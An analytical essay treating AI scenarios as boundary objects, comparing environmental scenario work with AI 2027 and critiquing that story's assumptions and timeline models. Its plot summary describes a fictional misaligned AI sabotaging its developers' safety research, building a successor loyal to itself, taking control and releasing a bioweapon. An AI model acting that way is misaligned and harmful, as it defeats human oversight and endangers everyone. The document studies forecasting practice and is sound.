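# AI scenarios and tabletop exercises as shared objects between forecasters, policymakers and the public

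## What a boundary object is, and what kinds of AI scenario there are

An AI scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years, with causes, actors and dates. Some scenarios are written stories, and others are tabletop exercises in which officials act out a crisis. Forecasters, governments and newspapers use them for different purposes. Sociologists call something a boundary object when several communities use it together without agreeing on what it means.

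In an invented example, a group of forecasters publishes a story in which, early in 2029, an American company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The company uses the system for AI research, which then runs ten times as fast, and by late September it has AI far above human level. Forecasters call this period "takeoff". In July, during takeoff, foreign spies copy the system. A forecaster at another institute focuses on the tenfold figure, thinks a threefold speedup is more likely, and looks for the calculation behind the figure. An official on a national security staff hardly notices the figure. He is interested in the theft, and wants to know who finds out, who has the authority to respond, and how long they have, which in the story is about ten weeks. A woman who comes across the story in her newspaper remembers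 2029 and the ending, and wonders what her daughter should study.

These people could discuss "the 2029 story" sensibly, but the official's ten weeks depend on the tenfold figure. At threefold, the same research would take about 33 weeks, and he might plan quite differently. If he never hears the forecaster's objection, he won't know that anyone disputes the number he is relying on. The same could happen with real scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read story about the arrival of superhuman AI.

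### The museum in Berkeley

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. They wanted to know how people with very different aims manage to produce findings that hold for all of them. They found that the museum's work went well without general agreement, contrary to the usual explanation that nature forces everyone to agree.

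Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune and a keen amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, salaries and expeditions. She wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns displaced them, and had little interest in theory. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted to support his theory that changes in the environment drive natural selection, which required detailed observations from the same places over decades. The amateur collectors wanted standing for their conservation work and enjoyed the camping. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to stop one from hitting an animal on the head, which broke the skull and spoiled the specimen. The university's administrators wanted the museum to bring prestige and measured its value in dollars.

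Grinnell got usable science out of this mixture partly by standardising methods. He gave collectors a fixed format for recording where and when they caught an animal and in what habitat, which an amateur could follow without knowing any evolutionary theory. Museum staff used the specimens and field notes to list the species present at each place, then turned the lists into maps. They laid these over maps of temperature, rainfall and other environmental factors, and the closest matches suggested what was limiting each species' range. People could work together without agreeing on why the animals mattered, as long as they agreed on how to label them.

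According to Star and Griesemer, the groups needed objects they could all use, as well as methods. The clearest case is the map of California. The collectors' and conservationists' maps looked like ordinary road maps, with campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show abstract "life zones". Both groups could refer to the same California while doing unrelated things with it. Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as something "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". It is loosely structured when the groups share it and tightly structured when one group uses it for its own work.

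They list four types, though they did not mean the list to be complete. A repository, such as the museum's collection, lets people take what they need without negotiating over purposes. An ideal type is a deliberately vague description, like the concept of a species, which matches no single specimen. Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents, as with the two maps. Standardised forms are used to collect the same kinds of information from many places.

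A detailed AI story fits this scheme awkwardly. The outline of California was useful because it was nearly empty and each group could fill it in. A story with named companies and monthly events leaves little to fill in. The detail makes mistakes easier to find for readers who know where to look. But for different groups to use the story in their own ways, each probably has to pick out the parts it cares about and skip the rest.

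The museum's boundary objects grew out of the work, and no one person or group designed them. Most AI scenarios, however, are written by a small team that sets out to reach several audiences. *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (2019) distinguishes designated boundary objects, which somebody has declared to be shared, from boundary objects-in-use, which people actually work with. Publishing a scenario "for policymakers" only makes it a designated boundary object.

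### Star's later conditions

By 2010 Star was unhappy with how researchers were using her concept. They had focused on interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups can understand and use the same object differently, and had neglected the rest of the concept. But nearly everything has some interpretive flexibility. A national flag means different things to different people, and that doesn't make it a boundary object in any useful sense.

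Star's essay of that year, *This Is Not a Boundary Object*, adds two requirements. First, the object has to serve joint work. According to the university guide *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, she argues that such objects arise when people with differing interests share a need for information to get something done. Second, people have to move between the loose shared form and the specific local ones. For example, a biologist shades the map for her own purposes, then goes back to the common outline to tell a collector where to go next.

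The narrower reading has persisted. *Boundary Objects as Dialogical Learning Accelerators for Social Change* (Terlouw, Kuipers and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 papers on boundary objects in health care and found that many focused on the object and neglected its social effects.

Joint work is the hardest condition for AI scenarios to meet. A forecaster and an official may well share a task, such as deciding which warning signs a government should watch for. It is much less clear what task either of them shares with the newspaper reader. She may talk about the story, vote with it in mind or change her career plans. These effects matter, but a story can affect millions of people in this way without being used for joint work, and so be closer to the flag than to the map.

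A related idea is the trading zone. In *Trading with the Enemy*, the historian of physics Peter Galison describes groups that agree on the terms of an exchange, often in a limited common language, but disagree about what the exchanged items are for. Sims suggests in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy* that boundary objects are one way such zones work.

### Predictions, explorations and proposals

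*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios into three types by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. A predictive AI scenario might give the year in which its authors expect AGI. An exploratory one might explore how a government would cope if AGI came within three years, without predicting that it will. A prescriptive one, which futures researchers usually call "normative", starts from a desired outcome, such as a treaty limiting the largest training runs, and sets out the steps that would lead there.

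Authors can mix these kinds of scenario, and readers can mistake one for another. Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios* gives the example of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that used a computer model to project population and resource use. The projections showed where the world was heading if nothing much changed. Goeminne and Mutombo attribute much of the distrust that followed to people misunderstanding what such information was for. An AI scenario runs the same risk whenever its authors describe a possibility and a headline writer takes it as a prediction.

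Scenario writing of this sort began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the management magazine *strategy+business*. Pierre Wack later made the method famous at the oil company Shell, whose planners got credit for foreseeing the 1970s energy crisis. SRI's *Scenario planning* describes SRI, another research institute, as among the first to formalise the technique for businesses and governments. The methods soon multiplied, and *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) sorts them into three schools to try to clear up the confusion.

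Many planners in this tradition write several stories at once. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the techniques, treats this as basic because the future is uncertain and people should prepare for more futures than the one they expect. A single vivid story doesn't prepare readers for the others. Its authors may hold a wide range of views about what will happen, but the reader sees only one path.

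In an exercise, unlike a written scenario, the participants supply part of the plot. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an invented situation, and people in assigned roles discuss it and decide how to respond. In a wargame, strictly speaking, opposing players make moves and a referee or a set of rules determines the results, though people often also use the word for tabletop exercises. Outsiders usually learn about either only through the after-action report, in which the organisers describe what happened and what they learned.

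Disputed premises can enter a tabletop exercise in more places than they can enter a story, through the opening situation, the role sheets and the referee's rulings. If the facilitator begins by announcing that AGI exists, the players can't question whether it will. This is a reasonable way to test an emergency plan, but the players' behaviour is not evidence of whether or when AGI will arrive, however seriously they took the crisis.

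### Modal and median years

Dates cause a particular kind of misunderstanding, because a forecaster who gives a single year has to choose which feature of her beliefs it stands for. Suppose that she spreads her probability for the arrival of AGI like this (the numbers are invented):

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 18% | 28% |
| 2030 | 12% | 40% |
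| 2031 | 8% | 48% |
| 2032 | 7% | 55% |
| 2033 to 2040, spread evenly | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

The forecaster's modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, is 2029. Her median year is 2032, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. She can set a story in 2029 in good faith while believing there is a 72% chance that AGI will come later or never. A newspaper reader who thinks she gives AGI even odds of arriving by 2029 is three years too early.

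Criticism can also change the median without changing the modal year. If a colleague persuades the forecaster to move ten percentage points from 2030–2032 to the bottom row, her median slips to 2034, but her modal year and the date in the story stay the same. A reader who follows only the story would not know that she had changed her forecast.

### Two working tests

The two tests below are fixed questions to ask about each AI case. They borrow from Star, but they are working tools made for this comparison, not established theory. Someone else might reasonably choose different criteria.

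The first is integration. A scenario integrates its communities if each group does its own work with it, all of them recognise a common core, and corrections from one group reach the others. The first two conditions come largely from the museum. The third is an addition, needed because people at the museum worked together smoothly by leaving their disagreements alone. A collector's odd beliefs about evolution did no harm as long as he filled in his notebook properly, but a disagreement about a forecast may concern the very thing the other groups are relying on.

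Correcting a source does not correct the copies already made from it. Grinnell complained that many errors in the published literature began as mistakes on specimen labels, and that by then they were practically impossible to stop. *Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* offers engineers a partial remedy, recommending that they manage releases so that only one official version is in circulation. Scenario writers can revise their own website, but they can't recall last year's newspaper articles or a slide in a ministry briefing.

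Some evidence, though not very strong, suggests that groups can cooperate without learning from one another. In the health care review, Terlouw and colleagues looked for "reflection", in which groups come to see their own practice through the eyes of others. They found it in only some of the papers, and those tended to describe the more successful projects. The review covered 25 papers, which the reviewers classified themselves, so it can't show that reflection caused the success.

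The second test is for hidden assumptions. A key assumption is a premise whose removal would change the conclusion a reader draws. It is hidden when specialists dispute it and the reader does not recognise it as an assumption. In the invented story, the tenfold speed-up is a hidden key assumption for the official, even if a long discussion of it appears in a technical appendix that he never opens. It is also a key assumption for the rival forecaster, but not a hidden one, because the forecaster recognises it. The company's invented name is an assumption too, but not a key one, because changing it would not affect the reader's conclusion. The plot depends heavily on the premise that AI systems need electricity, but that premise is not hidden because nobody disputes it.

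A premise may be hidden from one reader and obvious to another, so a close reading of the scenario can't settle whether it is hidden. Published disagreements show what specialists dispute, and changing the premise and reworking the argument shows whether a conclusion depends on it. Only what readers wrote, said or did afterwards can show what they recognised, and such evidence is likely to be scarce. Star and Griesemer had the same problem in their museum study, because the university's archives held plenty of material from the museum's director and patron but much less from the trappers.

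## Environmental scenarios: where the idea was tested first

Star and Griesemer had little evidence of what the trappers thought, but researchers working on food, land use and climate have more evidence of their own participants' views. They have written scenarios for or with officials, treated the scenarios as boundary objects or something close to that, and sometimes asked users afterwards what they thought of them.

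### Food security in East Africa

In 2010 CCAFS, an international research programme on climate change, agriculture and food security, began a series of three workshops on the future of food in Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. *Participatory scenarios as a tool to link science and policy* (Chaudhury, Vervoort and colleagues, 2013) describes the workshops. CCAFS wanted governments to act on research, and the organisers had two likely users in mind, a regional association for agricultural research and a regional climate centre.

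The participants listed the forces that could change the region's food system by 2030, then picked two that were both important and very uncertain. One was whether the countries would integrate politically and economically or carry on separately. The other was whether governments would plan ahead on food and the environment or only react to shocks. Combining the two gave four futures, and the participants wrote a story for each. Even in the most favourable one, livestock herders, small farmers and fishers are worse off, although stable governments invest in infrastructure, the economy grows and a long-agreed afforestation programme finally goes ahead. If the region integrates without planning ahead, trade booms while water runs short and the soil erodes.

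The group chose 13 outcomes to follow through each story, including food affordability, soil quality and forest cover. After the stories were developed, modellers began working out how to quantify these outcomes. That work was unfinished when Chaudhury and colleagues wrote, and the team already knew that existing data would not cover every outcome. Early feedback suggested that the work was useful anyway, because deciding how to measure an outcome made participants deal with knowledge from outside their own field.

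Chaudhury and colleagues judged the workshops by three criteria from earlier work by Cash and colleagues on how research reaches decision makers. Credibility is whether people think the evidence and arguments are technically sound. Salience is whether the information bears on a decision they have to make, and reaches them in time and in a form they can use. Legitimacy is whether they see the process behind it as fair, inclusive and unbiased. A scenario can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, an excellent crop forecast that arrives a month after the budget vote is credible but not salient. A scenario can also meet all three criteria and still be wrong, because they concern what people perceive.

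After the third workshop, 14 of the 17 people who had been involved throughout filled in a questionnaire. Thirteen thought the process was fair, and twelve said the facilitators were key to translating jargon. Eleven thought no single perspective had dominated, and about as many said the exercise helped them tell a prediction from a plausible future. Ten expected the scenarios to be useful for making policy.

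The weak point was the mix of participants. Across the first two workshops, researchers made up 56% of participants on average, policy people 37% and campaigning organisations 7%. No one represented farmers' organisations or private business, and the policy share fell from 44% to 30% between the first workshop and the second. All 14 respondents said important groups were missing. Half thought the experts present knew enough to make the scenarios credible anyway, while the other half thought the discussion had suffered and pointed to gaps such as fisheries.

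Thirteen of the 14 respondents called the process fair, even though all 14 said it had left people out. The questionnaire went only to participants, and a farmer who wasn't invited might have rated the legitimacy of the process differently.

They also disagreed about salience. Half liked the non-technical language and thought it suited policymakers, while the rest wanted more figures. CCAFS responded by continuing with the modelling, hiring a regional organisation to find the missing groups, and planning versions of the stories for radio, comics and theatre. It also planned workshops where officials would test policies under all four futures and report flaws in the scenarios as they went. The workshops would have given officials a real way to get the scenarios corrected, but they were still only planned.

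The study offers encouraging but limited evidence of integration. The sample is tiny, some of the evaluators worked for CCAFS, and nearly everything they measured was opinion. Chaudhury and colleagues said they would keep tracking whether anyone changed their practices.

The participants had chosen the two uncertainties themselves, so they knew that others were possible, but an official who later receives only the four stories may not realise this. In *Boundaries of the future*, Lazurko, Schweizer and colleagues (2023) identify ten judgements that designers make about what a scenario process will include. They argue that leaving these judgements unexamined puts the process's salience and legitimacy at risk.

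### Reindeer herding in northern Finland

*How boundary objects help to perform roles of science arbiter, honest broker* (Sarkki, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2020) describes a Finnish workshop with environmental administrators on how different ways of governing land use would affect the sustainability of reindeer herding. The researchers used quickly prepared scenarios as boundary objects to get the administrators to discuss the problems as herders defined them.

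The researchers describe their part in the workshop using three roles that scientists can play in policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions, an honest broker lays out options and leaves the choice to others, and an issue advocate argues for some options over others. They began as arbiters, presenting findings from their earlier research with herders. Then they acted as brokers and worked through various possible futures with the administrators, who by the end took them for advocates.

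Sarkki and colleagues attributed this to the exercise itself, which had reduced the number of policy options that the administrators could prefer. That could happen without anyone recommending anything. Suppose, for example, that an administrator arrives with four arrangements she could live with. The group works through the consequences of each and concludes that herding would survive under only two. She will now find the other two harder to defend, and she may well feel that the researchers have taken them away from her.

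The criterion used to compare the futures narrows the options. Once a group compares several futures by whether herding can last, it has ranked them, and its exploration works rather like a proposal. A workshop that started from another land user's problems might have ruled out different options. So a researcher can be neutral about the alternatives and still take a side by choosing the criterion.

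This may count in the workshop's favour under the test for hidden assumptions, because the administrators seem to have noticed that the exercise was pushing them in a particular direction. Readers of a smoother story might not have noticed. Sarkki and colleagues don't treat the outcome as a failure either. They think researchers who take on all three roles in turn can offer views of sustainability that break with comfortable conventions.

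There is probably a trade-off between a scenario's legitimacy and its usefulness for choosing policies. The East African participants may have found their process fair partly because it had not yet ruled out any of their options. A scenario that leaves everyone's preferred policies intact will offend no one, but it may not help much in choosing between them.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

In East Africa and Finland, the organisers were there to explain what the scenarios were for, whereas most readers of a climate scenario never meet the people who made it.

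Some shared objects in climate policy pass easily between groups without people needing to know the assumptions behind them. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* reviews several, including the 2°C target. But that target is a single number, while the RCP8.5 scenario included a set of assumptions about population, income and energy, and most of the people who used its results had no reason to look at those assumptions.

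RCP8.5 was one of four "representative concentration pathways", which researchers developed around 2011 so that climate modellers could all simulate the same futures. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre, though people sometimes mistake it for a temperature. *RCP 8.5: A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumed a large population, fairly slow income growth and modest technological progress. Without climate policies, these assumptions led to high energy demand and emissions.

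RCP8.5 was high even among published scenarios without climate policy, at roughly the 90th percentile, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. It didn't look outlandish at the time, because global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that RCP8.5 would lead to about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century.

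Modellers call a scenario without climate policy a "baseline" and use it to measure what policies achieve. Many people came to call this particular baseline "business as usual", which most readers take to mean the way things are going. The new name no longer conveyed that the scenario assumed no climate policy at all, or that most other no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found the description widespread in both scientific and popular literature.

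In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 required an unprecedented fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they thought exceptionally unlikely. The criticism that drew the most attention came in January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters argued in *Emissions*, published in *Nature*, that people should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

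Some climate scientists objected, for different reasons. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, was concerned partly with how others were using the argument. He pointed out that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier article by Hausfather. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, didn't object to dropping the phrase "business as usual" but doubted that this would achieve much.

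Schwalm and colleagues (2020) made the most direct defence of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its cumulative emissions were within 1% of the historical total, and that it was the best match of the four pathways up to 2050 under current and stated policies. This is a reasonable argument for using RCP8.5 to study the next few decades, for example to size a drain for 2045. But a good match up to 2050 can't establish how much coal people will burn in 2090, so an economist estimating damages in 2100 would side with Hausfather and Peters.

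But Schwalm and colleagues also called the scenario's emissions in 2100 "highly plausible", and that claim has held up badly. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions growth has flattened and that over the past decade the world has tracked RCP4.5, a middle pathway, more closely. A better argument for keeping some very high scenario is that some risks appear only at high levels of warming. Warming could also release carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, making the climate hotter than human emissions alone would suggest.

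The people who design scenarios for climate models have now largely accepted the criticism. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emissions trends. They cited Hausfather and Peters. The seven replacement scenarios have plain names such as "High" and "Medium", and no longer include a world without climate policy. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts warming in 2100 at 3.3°C under High and 2.9°C under Medium, which continues the policies in force in 2025.

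If RCP8.5 is taken as business as usual, progress since then has cut expected warming in 2100 by about 1.7°C. But the average no-policy scenario had only about 3.5°C of warming, and Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* puts the improvement from that starting point at around 0.7°C. So about a degree of the apparent progress comes from treating a high-end case as the expected one. RCP8.5's place near the top of the range was a key assumption for anyone who used it as business as usual, and many of them probably didn't know about it.

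The correction also changed as it spread. In May 2025 a White House executive order listed federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, and said that scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. This was close to what Hausfather and Peters had written. A year later, after the new scenarios came out, President Trump posted that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC had neither created the scenario nor made any such admission, and that nobody had built RCP8.5 as a forecast. Trump also didn't mention that the designers had dropped the lowest emissions paths along with the highest, because they no longer think the world can avoid overshooting 1.5°C.

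### What officials do with climate scenarios

Few researchers have asked officials what they think of scenarios. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Science-policy*, sent a survey to 278 national focal points, the government representatives who coordinate their countries' work under the UN climate convention. Fifty-seven answered at least part of it. On average, they rated emission scenarios 4.2 out of 5 for relevance to international treaties and 4.0 for relevance to national policy.

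Knowledge of the scenarios was patchier. Of the 44 officials who answered the question about familiarity, 12 didn't know what emission scenarios were or weren't sure what they expressed. Sixteen of the 19 from high-income countries were familiar with them, compared with 16 of the 25 from poorer ones. The true gap in knowledge may well be wider, because officials who never use scenarios had less reason to answer. The survey also predates the IPCC's latest full assessment, and it measured how relevant officials said scenarios were, not how they used them.

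More than three quarters of respondents wanted simpler communication, and nearly half asked for more detail, mostly about their own countries. These requests are compatible, but meeting both is a lot to ask of a global scenario. One official from an EU country said their government had built its carbon-neutral pathways on scenarios from 2000 because the newer data were too complex.

Support for joint authorship was weaker than the East African results might suggest. Sixty-one per cent thought scenarios would be more relevant if policymakers helped develop them, but those who knew the scenarios well were less keen. Some worried that officials with little commitment to cutting emissions would obstruct the work.

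Officials, especially those from poorer countries, wanted each set of scenarios to include a best guess. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to provide one. They regard plausibility as subjective, attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and warn against reading the Medium scenario as the most likely. An official who needs a single figure to plan a sea wall will probably still use the Medium scenario.

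## AI 2027: how the story was made and what it assumes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to give a best guess of how artificial intelligence will develop. Researchers who design climate scenarios decline to give officials a best guess. *AI 2027* was published on 3 April 2025 as a story with dated events, and its stated goal was predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. A few weeks later, the group reported that almost a million people had visited the website (AI Futures Project, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*).

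### The plot

In AI 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems and uses each one to help develop the next. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts pooling its companies' AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, Agent-1's successor.

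In March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better and much faster than the best human programmers. The company keeps it in-house and releases a cheaper version in July. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

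In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, which here means AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The American and Chinese governments hand over more and more control to their AIs, which build a robot economy. In 2030 the AI releases a bioweapon that kills almost everyone.

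In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker system, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence it eventually builds obeys the small committee in charge, which uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. China's AI is still misaligned, but the American one gives it resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation.

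### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and over 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and in technical work.

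The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The website credits him with the fun parts and the rest of the team with the boring ones. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that Alexander had spent much less time on the project than the others but was probably a very large part of its success.

The team finished the race ending first and thought it more likely. They added the slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They tried to write a version in which the world took much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but every version they considered seemed unrealistic because it needed governments to behave in ways they didn't believe in. The slowdown ending therefore depends on making AI safe turning out to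 be fairly easy, and Lifland agreed that humanity gets lucky in several places.

The team chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. For example, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with.

When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI, but his median had moved later by the time they published. They kept the date because they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years and moving the plot a year or two later would have taken a lot of work. Lifland told AXRP that the estimates of computing power went more or less straight into the story, whereas the forecasts of timelines and takeoff were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The team did not run a model, get 2027 and then write the story.

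### Where the caveats are

On the website, the story runs down the middle, next to a panel of changing numbers. Footnotes and expandable boxes give reasons for particular events, and five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, takeoff, the AIs' goals and security. In the PDF edition, the boxes become appendices. The caveats are scattered across the footnotes, boxes and supplements, and a reader can finish the story without opening any of these.

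| Caveat | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|
| Much of the scenario is guesswork | Introduction to the PDF |
| OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind | Main text, in brackets |
| 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, and the median years were later | A footnote at first; the website's introduction since November 2025 |
| AI coders speeding up algorithmic progress fourfold is an uncertain best guess | Footnote |
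| The changes of 2027 could happen up to five times slower or faster | Expandable box |
| The date for the superhuman coder relies on a trend continuing to speed up | Expandable box, with probabilities in a supplement |
| If the AIs still reason in readable English, the story becomes more optimistic | Expandable box |
| The forecasts rely substantially on intuitive judgement | Supplements, since December 2025 |

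The general warnings tend to be near the top and the specific ones lower down. From the general warnings, a reader learns to be humble about the scenario because much of it is guesswork, but doesn't learn which guesses the plot depends on. The specific caveats can change a reader's conclusions much more. For instance, at one fifth of the speed, the events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031, and a government would have years to respond instead of months.

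Soon after publication, Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people seemed to have missed the supplements, which he thought made the scenario a contribution to research and not just a cool story.

In a short aside, the main text of AI 2027 explains that OpenBrain is fictional, to avoid singling out a real company, and adds that its rivals are three to nine months behind. Only the lead is a key assumption, but a reader could easily take both for storytelling conveniences because they appear together.

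### The main assumptions

OpenBrain's lead matters because it makes one committee's vote decisive. If three companies were level, the other two might keep going when one slowed down. Lifland accepted that a closer race would probably narrow the gap between what companies have and what the public sees, and would perhaps be more dangerous. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher who mostly liked the scenario, thought the team had been too quick to assume a single leader. The team replied that most industries have one, and that in a very fast takeoff even a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. By 2026 they were less committed to that assumption. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a new story in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind, because several companies by then seemed to be competing for the lead.

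The plot depends on China being far enough behind to want to steal Agent-2, and close enough after the theft that the Americans are afraid to slow down. An appendix describes the theft in some detail, with insiders helping to copy the model in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. But Harms doubted that China would clearly be falling behind, and the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the team had underestimated China's chances of catching up or overtaking. Many people shared these doubts, and the team promised a separate post to defend their view.

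The story also depends on secrecy. In early 2027, only a few hundred people besides the Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. The policy writer Anton Leicht objected that AI companies need successful products to persuade investors to fund ever larger data centres. The team answered that takeoff would last only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product.

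Public opposition achieves little until late in the story. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, but the government carries on regardless. The team defended a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, pointing out that only 1% named climate change in a recent Gallup poll. In the story, the figure reaches 20% in October 2027, after the leak. The host of AI Explained expected more public anger than the story shows about AI systems that can hack, while Harms thought the public wouldn't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models.

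The AI Futures Project lists several of these premises as takeaways on its summary page, including the theft and the public's ignorance of the best systems. The list also includes the assumption with the most mathematics behind it, that AI will soon automate AI research. The team had to estimate when AI could take over the coding and how fast AI would progress afterwards.

### Faster-than-exponential growth

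In the main story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 after a couple of algorithmic breakthroughs. An expandable box gives a more general reason based on AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the trend continues to speed up, by March 2027 AIs could have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person years.

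The supplement *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) considers whether the doubling time would stay the same, lengthen or shorten. Lifland gave a 45% probability to its shortening, and Nikola Jurkovic gave 40%. In that case, their model made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. This is called "superexponential" growth, whereas in ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long.

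The difference is large. The model starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about a month and a half of working time, which is 1,000 times longer, or ten doublings. Lifland's estimate was ten working years, which is 80,000 times longer and takes a little over 16 doublings. If each doubling takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. Leaving out everything else in the model, the dates are:

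| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Unlimited | Never | December 2028 |

The full model's results differ from these because it also accounts for AI speeding up the research, the time needed to make the coder cheap and fast, and companies having better systems than they release. On this curve, as the last row shows, the total can never exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028 however difficult the job turns out to be.

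Peter Johnson, who posted his criticism on Reddit and the forum LessWrong, noticed that this makes the starting point almost irrelevant as well. He said you could start from "a sloth with an abacus" and still get AGI within a few years. He was right about the formula. If the AIs of March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, they would have been 900 times further from the goal. That would delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by almost four years if the doubling time were constant, but by only five months if the doubling time kept shrinking.

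The AI Futures Project admitted implementing the curve in a quick and dirty way, and agreed that it should make clearer how heavily the results depended on it. But the team argued that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because neither the recent data nor the theoretical argument would hold for something so weak. The team also said it had relied more on its other model, which starts from the date when AIs match the best human experts on a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each ability still missing, such as handling very large programs or working without clear feedback. The superexponential curve affects that model much less. In April 2025, Lifland's median from that model was December 2028.

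The theoretical argument for the curve is that long tasks resemble one another. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, but an AI that can manage a 100-year project already has most of what it needs for a 500-year one. Lifland adds that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, so its horizon must become infinite, which can't happen with a constant doubling time. This is a decent argument that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't establish when, and the team needed it to bend before 2027. The evidence for that was the faster doubling since 2024, which Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged was based on few data points.

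The pseudonymous critic titotal examined both models in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He thought that they had very little empirical validation and that the choice of curve was arbitrary. He also found that a graph the team had posted on social media did not represent a typical run of the model. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and paid him $500. They also agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found his alternative less plausible. They defended using judgement where data were lacking, and maintained that the model was still the best available. AI Futures Project's later *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers him more fully and also discusses what kinds of futurism are useful.

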